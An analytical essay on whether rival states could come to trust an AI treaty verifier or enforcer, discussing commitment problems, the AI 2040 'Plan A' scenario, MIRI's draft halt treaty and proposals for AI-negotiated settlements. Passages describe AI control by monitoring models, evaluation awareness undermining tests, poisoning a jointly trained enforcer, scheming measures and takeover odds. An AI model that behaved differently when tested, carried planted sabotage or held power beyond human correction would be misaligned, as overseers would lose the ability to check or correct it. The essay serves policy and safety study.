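# Can Trust in an AI Treaty Verifier Be Built Before Dangerous AI Capabilities Spread?

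## What an AI verifier would do, and why timing matters

An AI verifier is an AI system that judges whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it and reports what it finds. An AI enforcer can also impose consequences for a breach, from cutting off computing power to using force. No arms-control treaty yet relies on either. In September 2025, however, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty against the use of disease as a weapon, by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the proposal "brilliant", according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025).

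Some writers also want AI systems to police agreements on advanced AI. States would have to learn to trust such a verifier in steps. Meanwhile, the capabilities it is meant to police would be spreading from the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time, to other firms, states and individuals, a process called diffusion. The question is whether states can build that trust before dangerous capabilities spread.

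### Why rivals miss deals that both would prefer

War harms both sides, whoever wins, so there should be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational states fail to reach one. First, each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. Second, each side may have an incentive to break the agreement later, and no higher authority exists to enforce it, which Fearon called a commitment problem.

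Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, models two states, A and B, that divide a territory worth 1. State A would win a war with probability p, and war destroys a fraction d of the territory's value. Fighting is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. If B concedes p(1 − d), A does as well as it would by fighting, and B keeps 1 − p(1 − d), which is d more than it would expect from war. If p is one half and d is one fifth, each side expects 0.4 from a war, so any split that gives both more than 0.4 is better for both than fighting.

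Now suppose A expects to become much stronger, with p rising to 0.9. A could then demand 0.72, leaving B with 0.28. A may sincerely promise today never to ask for more than half, but nothing will force it to keep that promise, and B can still get 0.4 by fighting now. If B cares about the long-run division, it fights. Powell finds this mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, behind preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and disputes over things that themselves confer power. Disarmament creates the same problem, since a state that gives up its weapons strengthens its rival by complying. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the argument to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and holds that commitment problems especially would raise the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops it.

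Private information causes a different problem in arms control, because the evidence that would settle a rival's doubts also exposes secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who hold that monitoring must reveal enough to show compliance but not so much that it threatens the monitored state's security. Few arrangements do both. Soviet objections to on-site inspection blocked agreements during the Cold War, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts. The ideal check would disclose only whether a state complies.

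Even that ideal check would solve only part of the problem. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that verification does not change the payoffs. It helps two states that would each keep the agreement if they could be sure the other would too, but it does little for a state that expects to be at its rival's mercy in five years. That state needs a guarantee about the future, which requires an enforcer.

### What an AI judge would add

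An AI verifier is appealing because it could examine everything while disclosing almost none of it. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work, though for businesses rather than treaties. Two parties that distrust each other agree on a model, its exact instructions, the data it may take in and the answers it may give. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customer data carelessly. The model reads the company's code and database and can output only YES or NO, so the regulator learns the answer without seeing the code.

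The scheme requires that the model retain nothing between uses and that both parties can confirm that the agreed model and instruction ran. A human inspector can't meet the first condition, because she remembers what she saw. The model must also be trustworthy and capable enough for the task, which is by far the hardest condition to establish.

Cryptography can already answer some questions about private data without revealing the data. Under a proposal published in Lawfare, the United States and China would use such methods without an AI judge. One side would run agreed code on its own secrets, and the other could check that the result was genuine. But these methods need a precisely defined question, and "is this laboratory working on a weapon?" is not one. A language model can read plans, emails and notes that nobody could reduce to a formula, but the parties would have no mathematical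 proof that its answer was correct and would have to rely on assumptions about the model. When Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, to check solutions to a simple graph-colouring puzzle, 83 per cent of the solutions it approved were correct, but it approved only 14 per cent of the correct ones. That result is weak evidence about current systems, but the lack of a proof is a more lasting problem.

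Protected hardware can narrow the gap somewhat. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes running a generative model inside a sealed part of a processor that produces tamper-resistant evidence of what it computed, which several parties can check. This evidence would show two governments that the agreed model had run, but not that it had judged well.

Very little published work asks whether states could come to trust an AI system as the judge of a treaty in time for it to matter. The vocabulary hides the gap, because "AI verification" usually means something else. CSET's *AI Verification* defines it as determining whether countries' AI systems comply with treaty obligations: AI is the thing under inspection. Most of the literature shares that sense, and it assumes chips, cryptography and human inspectors:

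- *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of checks on large-scale computing, with a government body or a third party as the verifier.
- Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) covers mutual checks of hardware and code, and computing that stays confidential but verifiable.
- *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty in which any party may demand an on-site inspection of any facility.

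*Treaty-Following AI* comes closer, but it is about AI agents that refuse their own government's orders when those orders would breach a treaty. Such agents constrain the state that deploys them and do not judge other states. All this work is relevant, since an AI judge would need trustworthy data from somebody's sensors, but none of it shows that rivals would accept the judge.

### A ladder of authority

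How much trust a verifier needs depends on what it is allowed to do. The table lists five steps, using an imaginary treaty that caps the size of training runs, the long computations that produce AI models.

| Step | Example | If the system is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Analyse data for human inspectors | It sorts a year of electricity readings from data centres and picks out forty suspicious hours | Inspectors look again at the readings |
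| 2. Issue findings | It reports that one site carried out an illegal run | Governments reject the report |
| 3. Adjudicate disputes | The accused state says the site was forecasting weather; the system weighs the evidence and gives a ruling that both sides agreed to accept | The parties reopen the case or leave the treaty |
| 4. Trigger agreed sanctions | The ruling itself shuts off a tenth of the violator's AI chips for ninety days | The chips come back on, but the lost months do not |
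| 5. Hold force | It commands weapons and can destroy a site that the violator refuses to close | There may be no remedy |

Governments have barely begun to use AI for even the simplest of these roles. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* reports that when American officials explained the Trump proposal in Geneva in December 2025, they offered AI that would help states fill in their declarations and flag worrying research. They mentioned verification only in passing and did not link it to AI. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review argues that AI under the Biological Weapons Convention should go no further than supporting human judgement, and should never act as an automated arbiter. Fluegel found both enthusiasm and scepticism among specialists, but none of them saw a way for AI alone to close the treaty's verification gap. The same equipment makes medicines and weapons, so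 the evidence is ambiguous, and a more capable AI would not change that.

The second step has one real research example. Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained a neural network at the China Institute of Atomic Energy to tell whether an inspected object is a genuine nuclear warhead. Older methods compare the object with a stored template, which can leak design secrets and works only for warheads of that design. The Chinese team trained its network on simulated examples, so it needs no template. The system still needs military approval and the agreement of sceptical states such as the United States, according to Digital Watch's *China creates AI to detect real nuclear warheads*. The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025) reports that the team withheld specific data as classified, which leaves sceptical states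 with little to examine.

Less has been written about what a verifier should do beyond checking compliance. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves to future research how an agency should handle disputes over non-compliance and what powers it should hold. Nuclear practice separates verification from punishment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance and refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions tamper-proof chips that cannot run a forbidden computation, which would combine the two roles.

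At the fourth step, mistakes are no longer easy to reverse, because the consequence takes effect before any government has considered the case. Earlier steps can also become hard to reverse if a state scraps weapons or dismisses its own inspectors because of the system's findings. At the fifth step, irreversibility is part of the purpose. An enforcer solves Powell's problem only if the stronger party cannot switch it off when the bargain becomes unwelcome, but this also means that nobody can easily correct the enforcer.

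### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo distinguishes two kinds of "handing over to AI" that are often confused. A trust-handoff puts AI systems in a position where they could do grave harm if they chose to. A decision-handoff lets AI systems decide in practice, even if a human formally approves. Kokotajlo expects leaders to make the trust-handoff too early and the decision-handoff too late.

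Officials at an inspection agency can make every decision themselves and still have to trust an AI system. If the AI writes and maintains the software for all the treaty's sensors, a hidden flaw in that software could blind every sensor at once. An AI can also make decisions without being trusted with much. If it only sorts minor paperwork errors on an isolated machine, and officials approve whatever it suggests without reading it, the AI is making the decisions but could do no grave harm with them. A rule that a human must sign each finding therefore doesn't ensure that humans make the decisions, and it doesn't limit the harm an AI could do through its other work.

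### Three kinds of diffusion

A verifier's chances of success depend heavily on whether a capability spreads to a rival state, to many firms, or to anyone with a downloaded model.

The literature mostly deals with policing a rival state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the example of the United States and China checking each other under a bilateral agreement. Such parties have signed an agreement, can grant access, and have much to lose if a violation is exposed. Large training runs also need large sites. Analysts measure a run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and a stock of chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 AI chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* bases its whole method on accounting for all large-scale use of AI chips. The main danger is a covert project, meaning AI development hidden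 from the other parties.

Verification takes more work when there are many firms, though a government can still license companies on its territory and answer for them abroad. States outside the agreement are harder to deal with. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) says they would have to be cautious, behind in AI development, deterred or otherwise blocked.

Inspection would not work at all in the last case. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall them. Its users have signed no treaty, need no large site to run a small model, and are far too numerous to visit. A verifier built to watch a few hundred data centres would have to watch private computers everywhere, and few states would agree to that. Other defences may work better here. On biological weapons, RAND (2026) argues that cutting off access to key materials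 and information may stop a lone individual, whereas a state programme is more likely to respond to higher costs or a greater chance of getting caught. An AI verifier would mostly raise those costs and the chance of getting caught.

Capabilities also spread to more actors over time. Algorithmic efficiency improves each year, so a given capability needs less computation, and work that once took a vast data centre can be done in a smaller one. The open-weight lag is the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its appearance in a model that anyone can download. After that, a treaty between two governments can no longer contain the capability, however good its verifier is.

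### The race and the four answers

A verifier therefore has to earn enough trust for the level of authority it will hold before the dangerous capability spreads beyond the places it can watch.

Trust in verification has historically come slowly. The IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after the agency's founding. The evidence for trusting an AI judge is also weaker than the evidence Cold War inspectors had about missiles. They could tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from the outwardly identical SS-25 by its neutron signature. Methods for reading the inner workings of neural networks are not yet mature enough to give conclusive evidence that AI experts would all accept, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Behavioural tests are limited by evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being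 tested, because good conduct in a recognised test is weaker evidence of good conduct elsewhere. If AI shifts power between states quickly, it also worsens the commitment problem that the verifier is supposed to relieve.

Writers who take this race seriously give four broad answers. The first is to slow frontier AI development to give trust time to develop. The second is to hand enforcement to AI early, because its proponents think AI-enforced deals could come quickly once they begin and that waiting is more dangerous. The third is to rely on deterrence, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed regime in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The fourth is to accept that capabilities will spread and focus on building defences during the adaptation window, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability.

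## The case for slowing the frontier so that trust can catch up

Governments come to trust an inspection system over years, as they watch it catch small violations and recover from false alarms. The last stretch of AI development could be much shorter. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports an estimate by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes forecasts and scenarios. Lifland thinks that if companies raced at close to full speed, about a year would separate an AI that can automate coding from one capable of taking over. A verifier that started work at the beginning of that year and needed five years to earn trust would not have earned it in time.

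Slowing down would also ease the cause of Powell's commitment problem. If an agreement stops both sides from making a sudden jump in strength, it removes that reason to strike early without requiring either side to trust an AI enforcer. Each side only has to check whether the other is preparing to jump. Human inspectors and chip records may be good enough for that, since the largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. AI judges could be introduced later, after inspectors had built up years of cases to test the judges against.

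### Plan A, from 2029 to 2040

The most detailed version of this argument is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario that recommends a course of action called Plan A. Its six authors, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, recommend the plan but do not expect it to happen. Five of them gave it odds ranging from 3 to 15 per cent. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario assumes the American government follows their advice. It is useful for showing whether the plan's steps fit together.

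In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened. In 2029 an American president proposes joint limits, and China accepts. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some passages of the scenario, gives two reasons for China's acceptance. Chinese leaders have their own fears of losing control, and they would benefit from an enforced tie because China is behind.

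The first year's checks are deliberately crude. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers publish their big purchases and sales, each government sends inspectors to the other's sites, and everybody pauses new training runs. People can keep using existing models while technicians fit the data centres with devices that confirm no training is under way. Alexander thinks engineers could have these devices ready in one or two years. By the end of 2029 most countries have joined.

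Tracking the chips is feasible because so few companies can design or make them. Declarations begin with firms that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million. Within a year they cover every company with more than 0.001 per cent of the world's AI computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Investigators cannot trace about 1 per cent of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no customer records and some chips have gone out of service. Satellite images reveal half of the missing chips, and the two governments offer cash and amnesty for the rest. Alexander gives a slightly lower success rate, 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The chips then go into licensed data centres that both sides audit. Each side builds new data centres where the other could destroy them if the deal collapsed.

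Under the plan, training resumes in 2030 with a capability ceiling that the two countries raise together. Each country regulates its own companies and lets others check, without a global regulator, as Rodriguez and Cox explain in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. The plan calls for progress to come mainly from more chips rather than better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but nobody can recall a leaked algorithm.

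In 2035, when AI matches the top human experts in every field, the parties pause again, this time for alignment research, the work of getting an AI's goals and behaviour to match what people want. Until that research succeeds, safety depends on control, which means limiting the damage even a hostile AI could do. The AIs work inside guarded data centres. Systems from other companies and countries monitor them and report anything suspicious to people, and testers keep trying to break these safeguards. Researchers also build deliberately misaligned models, under tight restrictions, to learn what such models attempt.

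The plan depends on two conditions, which its authors set out in the online discussion of their announcement. Control must work for AI systems up to the level of top human experts, and alignment research must then succeed within a few years. If control fails earlier, they would pause at a lower level of capability, and if alignment takes longer, they would extend the pause. Both adjustments work only if the parties notice the failure in time and the deal survives the delay.

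Authority passes to AI in about 2040, eleven years after the first declarations. Alexander separates a "policy layer" of government, which people keep, from a "sovereignty layer", which they hand over. A president would still make everyday decisions, but an aligned AI would control the nuclear missiles and would refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. This is the top step of the ladder of authority. It is also a trust-handoff, because by then people could no longer shut everything down if they wanted to.

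Lifland compared Plan A with other courses the United States could take from early 2029. Hamamoto lists his estimates alongside the odds that five of the authors gave for each course.

| Course | Time from automated coding to AI capable of takeover | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified slowdown (Plan A) | about 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
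| Sabotage China and spend the lead on safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| Leading company spends part of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| Race | about 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures, which are judgements rather than measurements, but he is confident that Plan A beats the alternatives in the table. Even under Plan A, he puts the chance of a takeover at more than one in four. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15 per cent.

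### Half a million hidden chips

Any limit on open development gives an advantage to anyone who cheats, so the case for slowing down depends heavily on how fast a covert project could move. In one branch of the scenario, China has about 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and around half of them are used for AI research and development. The covert project therefore has about 0.25% of the world total, or one H100-equivalent for every 200 used openly for research and development.

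In that branch, the hidden project reaches the level of top experts in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. One reader asked why it would need more than ten years to do what a full-speed race would have done in one, especially with nearly all research public. AI Futures Project replied that computing power is a key driver of progress and that a covert project would have very little of it. Published algorithms would help such a project, and the group gives this as a main reason for slowing algorithmic progress and relying on chips, which don't leak.

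The gap between open and hidden projects also widens. By 2034 the scenario has 60 billion H100-equivalents in the world, so half a million hidden ones would be one in 120,000. The gap matters if the two sides ever confront each other, but it has much less effect on whether a hidden project can build something dangerous, which depends on the chips it has and the algorithms it can copy.

The starting figure may be too low. If 1.5 per cent of chips went untracked, as Alexander's number implies, that would be 3 million out of 200 million, six times what the branch assumes. Alexander reports that a hidden project would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, but six times the hardware should shorten that time. However, one commenter believed that most such chips fail after about five years, which would hinder a project that couldn't replace them.

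Plan A also expects a covert project to get caught. It puts the chance that one would both stay hidden and move fast enough to win at less than 10 per cent, according to a passage that a reader quotes on the AI Futures Project's blog. By 2040 it is very confident that no covert project exists, because by then investigators have lie detectors and AI verification that protects privacy. An AI verifier therefore arrives partway through the plan, to close a gap that human inspectors left.

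Hidden chips are one of several reasons the deal cannot last indefinitely. Alexander points out that arms-control agreements break down. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow held for a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving. Once someone can train a dangerous model on a university department's hardware, inspectors would have to find a few scattered machines anywhere in the world, and he thinks a deal without trust becomes impossible. He concludes that the parties should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two. Plan A takes about eleven years to reach the point where its authors would trust an AI with force, which is already longer than the lower limit of a decade.

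### A halt that could last decades

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned of extinction from superintelligence, considers a managed advance too dangerous. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, someone who helped write MIRI's draft treaty complained that some plans leave only a couple of months to solve every safety problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), the draft treaty, would halt progress until superintelligence could be built safely, possibly for decades.

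The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the draft would allow. People could keep using existing models, but the draft requires monitoring for any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents.

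Clusters within the 16-chip limit could slip past the monitoring threshold but would struggle to break the ban, so inspectors can concentrate on finding large clusters. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training uses 40 per cent of that, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. The 500,000 hidden chips in Plan A's branch would pass 10²⁴ in less than an hour and a half.

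Besides limiting chips, the draft would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Officials would look for such research through interviews and whistleblowers. That is far more intrusive than counting chips, because the evidence may be a few pages of mathematics in somebody's notebook.

MIRI also insists that the halt be global. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else would reach the frontier, probably within a couple of years. MIRI therefore proposes that the two countries lead a coalition that would use export controls and sanctions against holdouts and, if necessary, disrupt their projects.

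Under Plan A, governments eventually trust AIs with their weapons, and they have until 2040 to find out whether they should. MIRI's draft instead leaves verification to states and postpones the question of trusting advanced AI until somebody has solved alignment. The halt could begin without anyone having to accept an AI judge. But it would also stop the development of more capable AIs that might one day verify compliance, so human inspectors would have to do that work for as long as the halt lasted.

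Plan A treats a halt as a serious option, and one co-author wrote that it might be the better plan. The main worry is that the agreement would eventually break down and the race would resume roughly where it had stopped. A reader suggested destroying the factories that make advanced chips, along with the machines that equip them, so that a restart would take another 10 to 20 years. AI Futures Project replied that this might work as well as Plan A, but that hidden chips would then give a bigger advantage. A project with 100,000 hidden chips would gain little while vast legal data centres existed, but if those had been dismantled, it could improve its algorithms for a decade and come out far ahead.

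### Algorithms that need fewer chips

Both plans rely on chips being scarce and necessary. A critic in the same discussion argued that researchers who can communicate freely will probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Limits on giant data centres would not stop them.

In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan replies that sudden leaps of this kind, which work with far less computing power than the frontier uses, seem to be rare. He would worry more if Plan A put many more resources into searching for one. This answer is reasonable for the next few years but less reassuring over several decades, and it does not address steady gains in algorithmic efficiency. MIRI concedes that models trained at its ceiling will become more capable, potentially much more, as algorithms and data improve. Its draft lets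 the parties change the thresholds, but they would have to reopen negotiations each time.

Plan A also creates a danger that a simple halt would not. Its stock of chips grows 300-fold between 2029 and 2034 while regulators hold algorithms back, so an enormous amount of hardware would be ready to run any breakthrough made in those years. One commenter therefore preferred to restrict the supply of chips heavily and let algorithms improve at whatever pace that allows, which he thought might gain 15 to 30 years on its own. The authors defend their version by arguing that governments can shut down or destroy the extra chips if something goes wrong, but that works only if governments act before the new algorithm has been put to use.

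### Publishing research or restricting it

Plan A would make nearly all AI research public but keep the model weights, meaning the trained parameters, inside guarded data centres. Under this "total research transparency", everyone could see code, experiments and records of training runs. Outsiders could also buy computing time in the data centres to run their own experiments. According to the scenario's supplement, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a cap of about one megabyte a second on outgoing data would help to keep the weights from leaking.

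That cap is a weak defence by itself. At one megabyte a second, a thief with the whole channel could copy out a model with a trillion one-byte parameters in less than twelve days. The paper describes the cap as one layer among several, and a public log would record everything that left.

They considered two stricter arrangements that still allow new training. In the first, researchers work inside a security boundary but can go home, and outsiders see only edited reports. In the second, researchers and auditors stay on site and cannot send any information out. They guess, very roughly, that about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under full openness, 47 per cent under the first arrangement and 14 per cent under the second, though they say they are not security experts. If these guesses are roughly right, the first arrangement would reduce leaks only modestly. The second would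 reduce them much more, but the rest of the world would have to trust the auditors inside.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* favors openness because it treats bad regulation as a greater danger than covert projects. Officials will have to decide which training methods are too dangerous to allow, and in a closed system the only experts with current information work for the companies being regulated. Openness would let academics and rival firms examine the same evidence. A cheat would also have to deceive everyone who might study the records, which is harder than deceiving a few overworked auditors. The paper even suggests that better decisions might be worth giving up several years of slowdown.

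The critic who feared efficient algorithms wanted the opposite policy. Only researchers with security clearance would see advanced work, and passing it on would be a serious crime. China and the United States would station officials in each other's laboratories. He pointed to American secrecy over military radar since the Second World War as proof that a government can restrict technical knowledge for a long time. He accepted that his policy would slow research drastically, and regarded the slowdown as most of the benefit.

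Another participant pointed out that if officials from both countries saw every discovery, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm and could run it in secret. The deal would then depend on each government being too frightened of the technology to use it. The participant conceded that even this outcome would be very bad news. Plan A objected that secrecy would damage public understanding of the risks, but was open to stricter limits if there were the political will and a way to reduce that harm.

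The case for openness has also weakened somewhat. The original argument was that companies would have little reason to race for better algorithms if rivals saw every discovery at once. But publication attracts researchers, who want credit for their work, and the first company to use an idea still gets a head start. According to a podcaster who interviewed him, Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the original argument, accepted the point about researchers and agreed that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulation.

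Another objection is that published techniques could improve open-weight models that people have already downloaded, which data-centre inspectors cannot reach. The podcaster who relayed Dean's concession offered no answer. Openness also matters if the agreement fails, because Plan A lets dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the frontier so that no single firm or state dominates. One reader observed that a collapse would then leave dozens of laboratories able to attempt superintelligence, up from one or two before. The plan slows the frontier and speeds up diffusion behind it, which is safe only while the weights stay secure and inspections continue.

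### Terms for Beijing and terms for Washington

Even perfect verification would not settle who gains from a deal. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A attracts China with the terms most likely to repel the United States, namely access to American algorithms and time for Chinese firms to catch up. Beijing would see a deal that protected the American lead as containment. In Powell's model, a range of settlements leaves both sides better off than war, but the model does not specify which one they should choose. A country that is ahead and expects its lead to grow will want a settlement that gives it more than parity.

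Alexander answers that the American government would agree once it saw that it had lost control of the situation and could not slow down alone without losing to China. If Washington came to believe that nobody could control superintelligence, a lead in building it would be worth much less. Another reader doubted that fear would be enough, because each government could still gain an advantage from AI slightly more powerful than the agreed limit. The reader expected frightened governments to set a lower limit and then cheat on it.

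China's motives may be more complicated than the scenario allows. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog noted that slowing America could be a goal in itself. Beijing might sign while running a covert project, content with the delay even if the project never succeeded. The scenario's estimate of less than 10 per cent covers only a project that wins outright, not this possibility. Others asked why Xi Jinping and his circle would accept a deal that made Chinese citizens rich but reduced the leadership's power. One reply was that losing the race to the United States would threaten them more.

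Bargaining would also continue after the signing. Plan A caps robots as well as chips, and in 2032 the United States may have 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that these caps would be the hardest part to negotiate, since there is no obvious number for the parties to agree on.

Neither plan claims to have solved the political problem. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* admits that leading companies and much of the American executive branch would probably oppose total transparency. MIRI acknowledges that its treaty gives up the American lead and that the political will for it does not exist, but offers the draft so that one is ready if that changes. Friedman's objection is therefore a reason to think such a deal unlikely, but it does not show that the deal would fail if both governments came to want it.

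### Evidence that officials can explain away

In the discussion of Plan A, a sceptic imagined what might happen if the deal existed and inspectors found something worrying. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about training data, and academics begin to suspect that its model has become smarter in a way that standard tests miss. The responsible American agency has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined to protect fish from an offshore data centre. By the time it opens talks with India, companies elsewhere have copied the method. A month later, one measure of scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend) may have risen a little. The president is busy with a war and an environmental conference, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over a disputed score.

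The company in the story leaves out details that others would need to reconstruct its method. The evidence is also ambiguous and slow to arrive, and every official has a respectable reason to wait. The sceptic concluded that regulators could slow algorithmic progress this way by no more than about half, and that the companies and countries most willing to bend the rules would gain an advantage. He trusted governments far more to control chips and factories, because they are physical objects.

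*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers a similar criticism. It says American and Chinese regulators would ban the most dangerous lines of research, and anyone could check their work because the evidence behind each decision would be public. Public evidence would make a dishonest excuse harder to sustain, but it would do less to resolve honest disagreement and would not stop a president who has read the evidence from deciding to wait.

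MIRI's FLOP thresholds leave less to argue about, since a training run either exceeded 10²⁴ operations or did not. Its research bans are easier to dispute, because officials must judge whether a particular paper advances towards superintelligence. A trusted AI verifier could give both governments the same reading of a disputed result within hours, but under either plan people would still decide whether to act on it. Removing that choice would mean letting the AI impose the penalty itself, and Plan A does not give AI that kind of power until about 2040.

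## The case for handing over early

Plan A delays trusting AI systems with force until about 2040, and this delay is workable only because two governments agree to slow down together. If they refuse, the race continues, and the side falling behind has the motive for war that Powell described. People who favour an early handover think this danger is greater than the danger of trusting AI systems too soon. They also expect AI to help rivals build trust faster, because two rivals can train a model together or examine its parameters, which they can't do with a human judge.

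### A settlement that AI systems negotiate

The boldest version of the argument is *freeing thucydides*, a short and openly speculative essay from 2026. The title refers to the Thucydides trap, which is Powell's commitment problem between a rising power and a declining one. The author credits the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris with the idea that AI could end such traps.

The essay describes two ways the rivalry over advanced AI could end. One country may grow so fast that it dominates the rest. Otherwise, while the outcome is still uncertain, every side has reason to let AI systems negotiate a settlement in which each side gives up its military power in exchange for a guaranteed share of the future. Either way, a single authority ends up with all the weapons. An AI in that position could keep them indefinitely, because it would not die and would have no outside rivals.

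Some states have built an enforcer over themselves. The American states gave control of their forces to a federal government, and members of the European Union gave up parts of their sovereignty. Rival great powers have never had an institution they would trust in this way. The essay suggests that an AI could fill that role if there were strong guarantees that it would follow a fixed set of rules for as long as it ran. AIs would have to be able to construct such a deal, and people would have to trust them.

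States with incompatible goals can still make a deal. Suppose two equally matched states claim a city that neither will share, and each again expects 0.4 from fighting. If they toss a coin instead, each expects 0.5 and the city survives. States don't settle wars this way because the loser of the toss could refuse to hand over the city. An enforcer would prevent that. An exception in the essay is a state that values its rival's losses for their own sake, since it would count some of the destruction as a gain.

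AI negotiators could still reach a deadlock. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* considers an AI that commits early to a high demand, hoping its counterpart will give way. If the counterpart does the same, the two demands may be incompatible. Better ways of making binding promises would therefore also let each side bind itself to terms the other cannot accept.

### Building the enforcer together

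*freeing thucydides* suggests several ways for rivals to gain confidence in an AI enforcer. Their existing AI systems could jointly train a successor. The rivals could also inspect each other's model weights or hold weights in joint custody, for example by splitting a digital key so that neither government could run or alter the model alone.

Sabotage is the obvious danger. One side might add training data that teaches the enforcer to ignore a certain kind of factory, and this might go unnoticed for years. *freeing thucydides* concedes that a jointly trained system could contain subtle sabotage, that inspecting weights does not by itself show how a model will behave, and that every verification method needs verifying too. But its author thinks that large-scale concealment is hard and that the parties would accept some remaining risk if the alternative were bad enough.

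Powell's model gives a rough idea of how much risk that might be. If two equally strong states fight a war that destroys a fraction d of the prize, each can expect (1 − d)/2. An equal settlement would give each one half, but if there is a chance q that sabotage would leave a state with nothing, the settlement is worth (1 − q)/2 to that state. It should accept whenever q is less than d. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the state should tolerate up to a 20 per cent chance of such sabotage, and if war would destroy four fifths, up to 80 per cent.

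This supports the essay's claim that a deal need not be perfectly safe, but it assumes that governments can estimate q. They have no record of jointly trained enforcers to learn from, and a saboteur would choose whatever flaw the inspectors were least likely to find. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the enforcer has goals of its own, in which case both states could lose everything and neither would gain from the other's loss.

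The author doubts that human distrust would be much of an obstacle. By the time such a deal is possible, armies and economies may depend heavily on AI, and the systems a leader already relies on would negotiate the terms and explain why they are better than the alternative, which might be a pre-emptive war or falling hopelessly behind within months. This plausibly explains how a leader might come to agree, but it is a weaker reason to think the leader would be right, because the adviser, the negotiator and the future enforcer could all share the same hidden flaw. A Chinese leader who trusted Chinese systems also might not trust one that Americans had helped to train.

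### From small agreements to a permanent one

The handover could happen through a series of agreements, without a single grand bargain. The essay's author expects these agreements to accumulate very quickly by normal human standards once the process begins. If some arrangement is acceptable to everyone, the author argues, everyone would rather give up military power for good than leave the balance open to a future challenge. Each agreement would then be hard to undo and would make a more comprehensive one easier to reach. The AIs might not need superhuman intelligence, as the author thinks a billion trustworthy systems of human ability might be enough.

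The process is also most likely to break down in its early steps. Under a small agreement, both sides keep most of their weapons and chips, and the verifier can report a breach but cannot stop one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that agreements resting on verification alone become unstable and dangerous if states believe a rival could suddenly defect and gain by it. To get past this stage, the parties would have to give the system real power over them while each could still benefit from leaving. A state that expects to be much stronger next year also has a reason to refuse permanent terms today.

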